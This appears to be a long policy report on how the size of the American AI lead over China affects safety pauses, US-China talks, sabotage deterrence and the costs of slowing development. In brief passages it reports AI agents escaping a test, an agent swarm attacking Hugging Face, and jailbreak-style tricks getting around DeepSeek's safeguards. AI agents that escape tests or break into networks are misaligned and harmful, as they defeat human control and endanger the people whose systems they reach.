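Six cases are too few to measure the effect of a lead. If leaders paused after 60 per cent of incidents and followers after 40 per cent, a researcher would need about 100 incidents in each group to detect the difference reliably. The cases do show that companies can stop for a few weeks without a long lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic both did so while close together. Anthropic's November decision shows that a company in a close race can also delay without a recent incident. But all six cases lasted weeks, far short of the years that Greenblatt thinks would most reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

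### Developers that are behind

Chinese developers are the obvious candidates for followers that cut safety to catch up, and they do publish less about safety. Anthropic's *2028* paper reports that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published safety evaluations. But Anthropic has an interest in making its Chinese rivals look careless, and a developer may test its models without publishing the results.

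The US government's tests also support this. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI may have a political agenda, as The Decoder noted about its later tests, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

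Chinese companies have made promises as well. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers, in commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. These commitments are voluntary, like most that American companies have made. The Chinese companies must also follow their country's binding rules on generative AI, however far behind they are.

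None of this establishes that being behind causes the difference. Chinese developers have less money and far fewer chips, so the same safety work takes a larger share of their resources. They also answer to a different government, with its own views on what makes a model dangerous. And a model six months behind the frontier may need less testing for new dangers, because American companies have already released models with similar abilities and seen what happened.

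Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and this affects safety more than their position in the race does. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to a few partners for nine weeks, and OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because each company controlled the only copies. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so it has to do all its testing before release. Developers that are behind don't seem to face more pressure to do that testing as they catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to the American models than most Chinese models had, but its launch results didn't include cyber or biological tests.

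## How does the size of the American lead affect relations with China?

A larger lead would give the United States more to bargain with but also give China more reason to fear falling behind permanently. That fear could make China less willing to accept limits on AI and, in an extreme case, more willing to sabotage American projects. Official talks on AI safety have gone somewhat better in 2026 than in 2024, even though the American lead has, if anything, shrunk.

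### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, makes the most detailed case for a large lead. In its first scenario, the US government has tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China can't match a major American advance of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

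| What changes | American lead of 12 to 24 months | Chinese models a few months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Democracies have time to set rules for frontier AI, and other countries join them | Authoritarian governments shape the rules, and cheap Chinese AI wins influence in poorer countries |
| Military power | The American advantage deters aggression and helps to protect computer networks | China makes better military use of slightly weaker models, and its hackers get into more critical infrastructure |
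| Safety practice | The leading countries promote safe and secure AI | Companies test less before release, and governments hesitate to regulate |
| Talks with China | The United States can give China reasons to cooperate on AI governance | The United States has less influence over safety in China (implied) |

The second scenario looks much like the present, since most estimates put released Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. Anthropic is in effect comparing today's gap with one about three times as long.

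Anthropic gives evidence for some of the paper's claims. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, which suggests that the United States could keep a large advantage in chips. It also reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Having such a model first is clearly useful for defence. Anthropic offers no comparable support for its claim about talks, such as an example of a negotiation that went better because of a large lead.

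The policies in the paper would also help Anthropic's business by promoting American AI abroad and holding back Chinese companies that offer cheap or free alternatives to Claude. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, points out that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The essay treats his present position as a reversal, though someone could consistently think that a race is dangerous and now unavoidable.

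### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side was courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. According to *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, Beijing sent foreign ministry officials without technical expertise, which limited what the two sides could discuss. But the two countries did agree in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

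President Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, returned to the subject at three meetings in 2026. Before the first, in May, US Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the talks would look for ways to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" (reported by Semafor). In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

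*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is smaller than it looks, because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology.

The alert channel could be useful whichever country is ahead. If American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese government network, Beijing might take this for an American attack. A quick message could prevent retaliation.

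According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

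The next day Bessent announced the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

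None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the September agreement includes no way to enforce or verify it. It describes the dialogue and the alert channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other so that neither starts a conflict by mistake. The promise about military decisions is also easy to keep, since even an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds has taken part in the decision.

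### Do talks go better when the lead is large?

A larger American lead could plausibly make China more willing to negotiate. If China were far behind and short of chips, it would have more to gain from a deal, and the United States could offer chips in return for restraint. Chris McGuire of the CFR takes a strong version of this view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculations.

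Center's experience suggests that a large American lead does not make China cooperative. If it did, the Geneva talks should have gone better than the recent ones, and they did not. He thinks the political situation has changed since 2024 because China now has several capable models, which give it confidence. He adds that more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss them a little more openly.

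This comparison is weak evidence, because much else changed between 2024 and 2026. Trump and Xi were negotiating a trade truce at the same meetings, and American models had started breaking into real organisations. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, a few weeks before the Beijing summit. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. A dramatic American advance may therefore have made China keener to talk even though the overall lead was modest, which would support a narrower version of Anthropic's claim.

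Talks also need a willing American government, and being ahead may make it less willing. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

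A large lead makes it harder to design limits that both sides would accept. Suppose the US is 12 months ahead of China. If both countries freeze development today, China stays a year behind throughout the freeze. If they agree instead to stop at a level that the US has almost reached, China can catch up to that level, and the US loses its whole lead. A longer lead makes the freeze worse for China and the common ceiling worse for the US. With a two-month lead, neither country would lose much under either arrangement. This fits the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a follower some way behind would rather race than pause.

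The chip rule of 16 November was a small test of McGuire's approach. Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on safety. He made no visible concession on AI, though three days was too short a time to expect one.

Bargaining power also depends on much more than AI. In an interview for *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* (Schneider and Chow, 2026), Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, says that China has used its control of critical minerals to put the United States "on the back foot". He also thinks that a choke point is worth little to a government without the will to keep using it. The United States might therefore gain less bargaining power from a longer AI lead than one would expect from the length of the lead alone.

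Some American analysts think China treats safety talks as another part of the competition. NIPP, a defence policy institute, believes China knows it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. Center thinks Beijing may see an American debate over slowing down as an opportunity to sell Chinese models around the world. R Street advises talking but signing nothing, because outsiders could not distinguish a research programme that complied with a treaty from one that broke it.

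These are good reasons to distrust an unverified promise to slow down, but much weaker reasons to avoid an alert channel or shared testing methods, which can help the United States even if China's motives are selfish. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries can cooperate without trusting each other. He criticises the idea that progress has to wait until China is desperate, because a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whichever country built it.

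### Chinese suspicion of an American slowdown

Several Chinese experts regard American proposals to slow AI down as attempts to contain China. Qi (2026) collected their reactions in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the state-run newspaper Global Times after Amodei called for pacing in September. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that Chinese progress had made American companies nervous and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

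Ma also predicted that no company would slow down. He was wrong, at least about short slowdowns, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training by then and Anthropic delayed its next model two months later. His suspicion about motives is better supported. Amodei's proposal included tighter chip controls, and Anthropic's *2028* paper openly recommends them as a way to slow China's progress. A Chinese official could read both documents carefully and conclude that containment was part of the plan.

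The Chinese foreign ministry was more restrained. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. The experts' harsher comments appeared in a state newspaper, which has reasons to print views that suit the government, so nobody outside the government can tell how closely those comments match what its leaders think.

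The Cairo Review essay argues that American attempts to hold China back will prevent any worldwide safety regime, because no such regime can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The 2026 talks, which took place after the essay appeared, suggest that this is too pessimistic about small agreements, since the two governments set up their dialogue despite four years of chip controls. A treaty that limited AI development would be much harder to agree on, because China would have to believe that the limits were meant to protect both countries.

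### Could a large lead provoke an attack?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has five steps:

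1. One country gets close to building a superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks.
2. Its rival expects to be in danger whatever happens. If the leader controls the system, it can dominate other countries, and if it loses control, the system threatens everyone.
3. The rival therefore threatens to stop the project. It could start with hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs and go as far as destroying data centres.
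4. The leader can make the same threat against the rival's projects.
5. Each country expects an open bid for dominance to fail, so neither makes one.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford explains that the proposal treats the first superintelligence as decisive because the country that has it could use it to build even stronger AI and improve its cyber attack and defence, so its rivals might never catch up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this kind of standoff may arise by default. If the threats of sabotage worked, they would hold back both the leader and the follower, and neither would need a lead to be careful.

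A simple calculation shows when a follower would attack. Suppose China's government rates permanent subordination as a loss of 100, and the retaliation that would follow an attack as a loss of 30. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the American project for good. Let p be the chance that the project would otherwise leave China permanently subordinate. China gains by attacking if 0.6 × 100 × p is more than 30, which means if p is above 50 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

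The length of the lead matters here only because it affects p. A two-year lead that China expects to close is less provocative than a six-month lead that it expects to become permanent. Economists and strategists disagree about whether a lead is more likely to close or become permanent. According to RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, one view is that rivals will invest and imitate until an early advantage wears away, as they have with earlier technologies. The other is that a leader in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, could keep its lead permanently.

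Anthropic's first scenario describes a lead that keeps growing because it attracts allies and talent, and it treats an "overwhelming" American advantage as a deterrent to aggression. An advantage that large might well deter an attack once it existed, but the scenario looks risky because, if China could see the advantage coming, the best time to attack would be before it arrived.

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that if the United States or China thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, it may fear subjugation, and that great powers with such fears have sometimes started preventive wars.

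RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* sets out the factors that make such an attack more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper's answer is that an AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter adds that teaching policymakers how much AI could change the world might therefore make them more dangerous, although few people would recommend keeping them ignorant. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might either strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger that is still unclear.

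In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants discussed how the United States should respond if China might reach AGI first. Their views on the advantage of getting there first affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. This is some evidence that such beliefs matter, but the case was hypothetical, and participants may have been bolder or more cautious than real officials would be.

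The Cairo Review essay argues that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips those companies depend on. The essay also says the belief that the other side is ahead matters more than the actual state of the race.

### The replies to MAIM

MAIM depends on each country knowing roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to know than the proposal suggests. A country could miss a secret project, or attack one that was nowhere near superintelligence. The size of a data centre reveals little about what its owner is using it for.

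Good security makes this problem worse. If a company isolated its research network, as the draft SL5 standard proposes, a rival that relied on spies would know less about the company's progress and might assume the worst.

Since Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the original proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers have proposed other ways to keep the peace. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) concentrate on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it.

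In the example above, better protection of the American project could make an attack pointless. If it cut China's chance of stopping the project from 60 to 25 per cent, an attack could gain China at most 25, while the harm to China would still be 30. But China would still fear subordination just as much. To reduce that fear, China would need defences of its own, which American planners might find hard to welcome. Protection also weakens MAIM, because a leader that no longer fears sabotage loses one of its main reasons for restraint.

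In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that capable states would threaten sabotage anyway. They think the right measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ignore the danger, but it does less to answer the objection about observation, since a threat can't deter a project that nobody has noticed.

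Deterrence and cooperation could also support each other. According to an archived RAND newsletter, one paper concludes that at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid the worst outcomes, but would take deliberate and careful diplomacy. The alert channel agreed in September is a modest example of such cooperation.

### Who would control an unmatched AI?

A lead big enough to remove all foreign competition would also remove a check on whoever held it. Anthropic makes part of this argument about China, pointing out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could end this dependence. The same reasoning applies to any government, and to a company whose AI is far better than everyone else's, because fewer people can refuse an order when fewer are needed to carry it out.

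Anthropic answers that elected governments should be responsible for the technology. Elections give American citizens some protection against abuse by their own government, but they don't protect people in other countries, who would have to live with the American advantage and can't vote on how the United States uses it. The Cairo Review essay adds that as companies keep their best models secret, even American allies will find it harder to judge how close the leading companies are to AGI.

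The government would find it hard to punish or replace Alder if it relied on the company for cyber defence and the next-best supplier was 18 months behind. If three companies were a few weeks apart, the government could switch to another. Close competition between American companies therefore limits concentration of power, but it also removes most of the lead time that any one of them could use for safety. *AI 2027* restores that lead time by pooling the country's compute in one company, which makes the concentration of power much worse.

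According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. On that view, the United States could harm its own institutions by trying to get far ahead, even if nobody wins the race.

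### Four positions compared

| Position | Pressure to cut safety | Incentive for preventive action | Bargaining position | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American lead (12 months or more) | Low from China, but American companies may still race each other | High for China if it expects the lead to be permanent | The United States is stronger but has less reason to accept limits | High, in a few American companies and the US government |
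| Narrow American lead (4 to 8 months) | Moderate, and mostly from other American companies | Low while China expects to catch up | The United States is somewhat stronger, but China has critical minerals | Moderate |
| Parity | High, unless both countries agree to pause | Uncertain, because each may fear a sudden breakthrough by the other | Even, and limits cost both countries about the same | Lower between countries, though each government may gain power at home |
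| Chinese lead | High for American companies trying to catch up | Moves to the United States | China is stronger, though the United States may still control important chips | High in the Chinese government if the lead is large |

Most of the evidence is about a narrow American lead, because that is the current situation. The entry for safety pressure is based on developers' short pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's reluctance to pause alone. The entry for bargaining is based on the 2024 and 2026 talks and China's use of its minerals. Neither country is publicly known to have attacked the other's AI projects, which is consistent with a low incentive for preventive action. However, successful sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure.

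Two entries in other rows have partial support. American companies race each other today even though China is months behind, and they would probably continue if the gap grew. RAND's exercise offers slight evidence that American officials would consider risky measures if China were about to take the lead. The entries in the parity row come mostly from formal models. The column on concentration of power rests on argument, because no country or company has yet had AI that its rivals couldn't match within about a year.

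## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

The United States could probably slow its AI companies by a few months and stay ahead of China, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that they would slow down too. Basic safety rules, such as required testing, would delay American companies by only days. Estimates become much less reliable for slowdowns of a year or more. The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones, because President Trump opposes slowing down and nobody has said how large a lead would be enough.

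### Amodei's plan

Amodei published the first part of his plan in September 2026. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan for pacing has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
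2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", as quoted by Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. On this view, American companies with a six-month lead can slow down by up to six months without falling behind.

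In November Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law would:

- require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it, and make the company disclose serious incidents
- require tests and audits by the government or licensed outsiders, and let the authorities block a model that poses unacceptable risks
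- make companies accept embedded evaluators
- make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation
- set safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability, and let the authorities stop the training or release of a model that falls short.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Researchers would have time to study a new model before it helped build the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait.

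Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety and security work. It has also moved its most sensitive models to computing clusters that few people can use, and started reviewing its training data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment. It delayed pretraining its next model but continued small-scale research.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic mentioned it in its stock market prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions, but Zvi reports that companies haven't given them the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

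### What a waiting period would cost

A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because the company could continue its research with older models. Suppose a new model makes research r times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of W days, the company does work that would have taken W/r days with the new model, so it loses W(1 − 1/r) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
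|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A company therefore loses little time to the rule while each new model helps research only slightly, but it loses much more once AI research starts to accelerate sharply. Amodei compares the rule to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The loss recurs with each generation of models, so a company that loses 18 days each time and trains two generations a year would lose about five weeks a year.

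The time lost at present is probably towards the low end. Freedom Bunker reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI systems doing research may account for 80 per cent of this speed-up. If so, progress without their help would be about 1.2 times the old pace, which means AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). One new model presumably adds less than this, so a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back by less than 36 days per generation. METR's estimate is hard to check, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

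Freedom Bunker objects that 60 to 90 days is a large share of any American company's lead. But the law would apply to every American frontier company, so their ranking needn't change. Although it wouldn't apply to Chinese companies, an American company obeying the longest wait would be doing research with models three months old. A Chinese company six months behind would have nothing as good unless it had stolen a newer model.

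### Would China slow down too?

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed. ChinaTalk argues that they wouldn't, and concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

Let L be the American lead in months, D the delay that the United States accepts, and c the share of that delay that also affects China. Then:

lead remaining = L − (1 − c)D

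If an American delay doesn't slow China at all (c = 0), a six-month lead runs out after a six-month delay, as Amodei suggests. If half of every American delay also affects China (c = 0.5), the lead lasts through a 12-month delay. If all of it does (c = 1), the lead never runs out.

Nobody has measured c, and it depends on how the United States slows down. AI Futures Project proposes controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level of capability. This kind of rule is fairly easy to compare with the lead, because the United States stays in front as long as American companies may build the AI before China can. Amodei's plan sets no such date.

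ChinaTalk also credits Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought with work on how the United States might pace AI development, but says nobody had combined such plans with IFP's estimate of how much distillation helps China. ChinaTalk combines them for two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits what companies may use to build models. In the other, companies keep building models but release them later.

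### Limits on compute and automated research

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability multiplies the compute a developer needs, so a company that gives up half its compute loses only one doubling, which is equivalent to 3.25 months at IFP's rate.

| Share of compute American companies give up | Advantage over Chinese companies | Lead from compute alone | Actual lead if China's drafting recovers half of it | Actual lead if China's drafting recovers a fixed 6.5 months |
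|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 20% | 12.8 times | 12 months | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

If American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose a quarter of the lead that compute provides. They would also lose a quarter of their actual lead if drafting lets Chinese companies close half of any gap. If drafting instead saves Chinese companies a fixed number of months, American companies would lose half of their actual lead. The loss is probably somewhere in between, since a smaller lead would leave Chinese companies less to copy, but they would still benefit from cheaper data and proven methods for a while.

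These figures include only a one-time setback from a cut in compute. But companies also use compute to find better algorithms, so a cut could slow their research for as long as it lasts. A developer working at 80 per cent of full speed falls 2.4 months further behind its original schedule every year. A fixed cap would reduce the lead further, because China would keep adding chips. If China's compute doubled under an American cap, the lead would shrink by another 3.25 months.

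A ban on using AI to automate research is riskier than a cut in compute if the ban lasts longer than the lead. Suppose the United States bans its companies from automating research with a model that makes research ten times faster, and a Chinese company six months behind later builds and uses an equally good one. The Chinese company could then close the six-month gap in about three weeks. A 90-day wait before using each new model for research avoids most of this danger, because American companies could use the model long before China had an equivalent.

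### Holding finished models back

Companies could instead finish their models at the usual speed but test them for longer before release. Capabilities would keep growing inside the companies, so this isn't pacing. ChinaTalk thinks American regulation is heading in this direction and expects such delays to preserve the real American lead and perhaps increase it.

ChinaTalk gives an example in which distillation and other ways of learning from American models save China about six months. If American companies wait six months longer to release their models, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

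The effect on Alder and Birch shows why the real lead could grow. Suppose Birch can match one of Alder's models seven months after its release by learning from it. Without that help, Birch would match it 13 months after Alder finishes it. Suppose also that Birch releases its own models as soon as it finishes them.

| How long Alder holds a finished model | Alder's real lead | Alder's lead in released models |
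|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 5 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| 14 months | 13 months | None, because Birch releases first |

If Alder waits an extra three months to release a model, its real lead grows by three months. The gains soon stop after that, because Birch can build an equally good model by itself in 13 months. Holding the model for much longer only gives Birch time to sell its own first.

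If American companies released nothing for six months, Chinese companies would keep learning from the models already on sale and almost catch up with them. Newspapers would report that China had closed the gap, even while the real American lead was growing. A government would have to trust private information about unreleased models to keep the policy in place.

The delay would also cost American companies revenue. Some of it would probably go to Chinese companies, but probably not all of it, according to ChinaTalk. According to Freedom Bunker, Chinese open-weight models cost as little as a thirtieth as much to run, and a congressional report in November urged the United States to build its own open-weight models because American companies had come to depend on Chinese ones.

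*America First* reaches a conclusion similar to ChinaTalk's, based on the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what had helped Moonshot. It suggests that coordinating the pace of American companies would probably also slow open models elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but neither article has tested it against a real slowdown. The closest test would be whether Chinese models improve more slowly after the pauses and distillation defences of 2026, but the tighter limits on rented chips would make the result hard to interpret.

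### Where the argument fails

Holding a model back stops Chinese companies from learning from it only if they can't get it another way, such as by stealing it. If Alder holds a model for eight months and Birch steals it after one month, the 13-month lead in the table disappears. A longer hold also gives thieves more time to steal a model they can't yet buy, so good security matters more.

Testing a model with partners and outside evaluators before release gives more people access to it, which makes leaks more likely. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day, even though Anthropic had limited it to selected partners. A Chinese company with the same access could have collected the model's answers for distillation months before the public release. But distilling a model through a few partner accounts would be slower and easier to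 notice than doing it through thousands of public ones.

**Published ideas and gossip.** Delaying a product doesn't stop Chinese companies from learning through research papers, blog posts and conversations between engineers.

If Chinese companies depend less on American models than IFP thinks, they would slow down less when American companies did. Defences against distillation should increase the American lead, but they could also reduce how much China slows down in response to an American slowdown. If distillation lets China recover half of the lead that the United States gets from compute, these two effects cancel out. The United States could slow down by 13 months before losing its lead either with distillation (a 6.5-month lead that shrinks by half a month for each month of slowdown) or without it (a 13-month lead that shrinks by a full month).

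A slowdown of several years would give China time to make its own advanced chips, which Astral Codex Ten expects to take until the 2030s. The case for slowing down without an agreement with China is therefore much stronger for a delay of months than for a delay of many years. AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, for example, relies on such an agreement.

### What ordinary safety rules would cost

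Most safety laws would slow companies down much less than any of these proposals. In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked at two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal bill. He estimated that specific safety demands like these would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. The main provisions require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results.

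He reached his figure in four steps:

1. Two non-profits that test public models, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth at most.
3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent.
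4. He added another 1 per cent for the rules that campaigners were likely to seek next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times China's compute. A 2 per cent rise in training costs would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times, which at IFP's rate would shorten the lead by about three days. If he had missed ten rules that each added 10 per cent of the original cost, training would cost twice as much and the lead would shrink by 3.25 months. His conclusion would therefore hold if he had made a large error in any one cost, but not if he had missed many expensive rules.

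Alexander's estimate doesn't cover Amodei's waiting period or a limit on compute, because both slow research directly. It also doesn't cover rules on how customers use AI, which he thinks could do more harm. He cites a 2024 Colorado law that would require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems for discrimination every year. He argues that China hopes to win by putting AI to use quickly, so burdening thousands of users matters more than adding 1 per cent to the costs of a few very large companies.

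Chip policy has a much larger effect on the lead than safety rules do. In the 2025 IFP projections that Alexander used, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, and ten times as much with it. If Nvidia were allowed to sell advanced chips to China, the United States would add only about twice as much.

| Policy | Effect on the American lead if China doesn't slow down too |
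|---|---|
| Disclosure, testing and audits (2% on training costs) | About 3 days |
| 90-day wait, when a new model makes research 1.25 times as fast | 18 days per generation |
| Halving American companies' compute | 3.25 months |
| Chip sales that cut the American advantage from ten times to two | About 7.5 months |

The last row is an upper estimate, because IFP's figures cover only the chips added in one year, and the total would take several years of sales to change that much. Even a tenth of this effect would be larger than the effect of Alexander's safety rules.

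Some safety rules might even increase the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights, and technology for tracking chips would make smuggling them harder. Alexander also thinks modest rules could prevent harsher ones after an accident. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly warns that a backlash against AI could produce broad bans on new data centres. It recommends preparing for a slowdown now, although it says the severity of the risks from automated AI research is uncertain.

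### China as an argument in Washington

Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Trump stressed the importance of staying ahead of China and said "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Bessent has been more open to cooperating with China on testing, but he has paired this with the competition over chips and hasn't endorsed an American slowdown.

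David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, replied that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Alexander accuses Sacks of inconsistency for opposing safety rules while trying to loosen controls on the chips that give the United States most of its lead. Sacks questioned whether selling chips abroad harms the United States, and some people argue that sales discourage China from developing its own. Alexander doubts this, because China treats making its own chips as a national priority whether or not it can buy American ones.

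According to Zvi, Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to restrict China's access to chips. He still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi thinks the United States' lead is large enough that this objection is weaker than Amodei suggests.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto also thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead, but he expects both governments to refuse to slow down.

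Zvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. This is a good question for anyone who cites China as a reason not to slow down. If China is the real obstacle, a verified agreement with China should change their mind. It might not change Trump's mind, since he also opposes global rules that might constrain AI.

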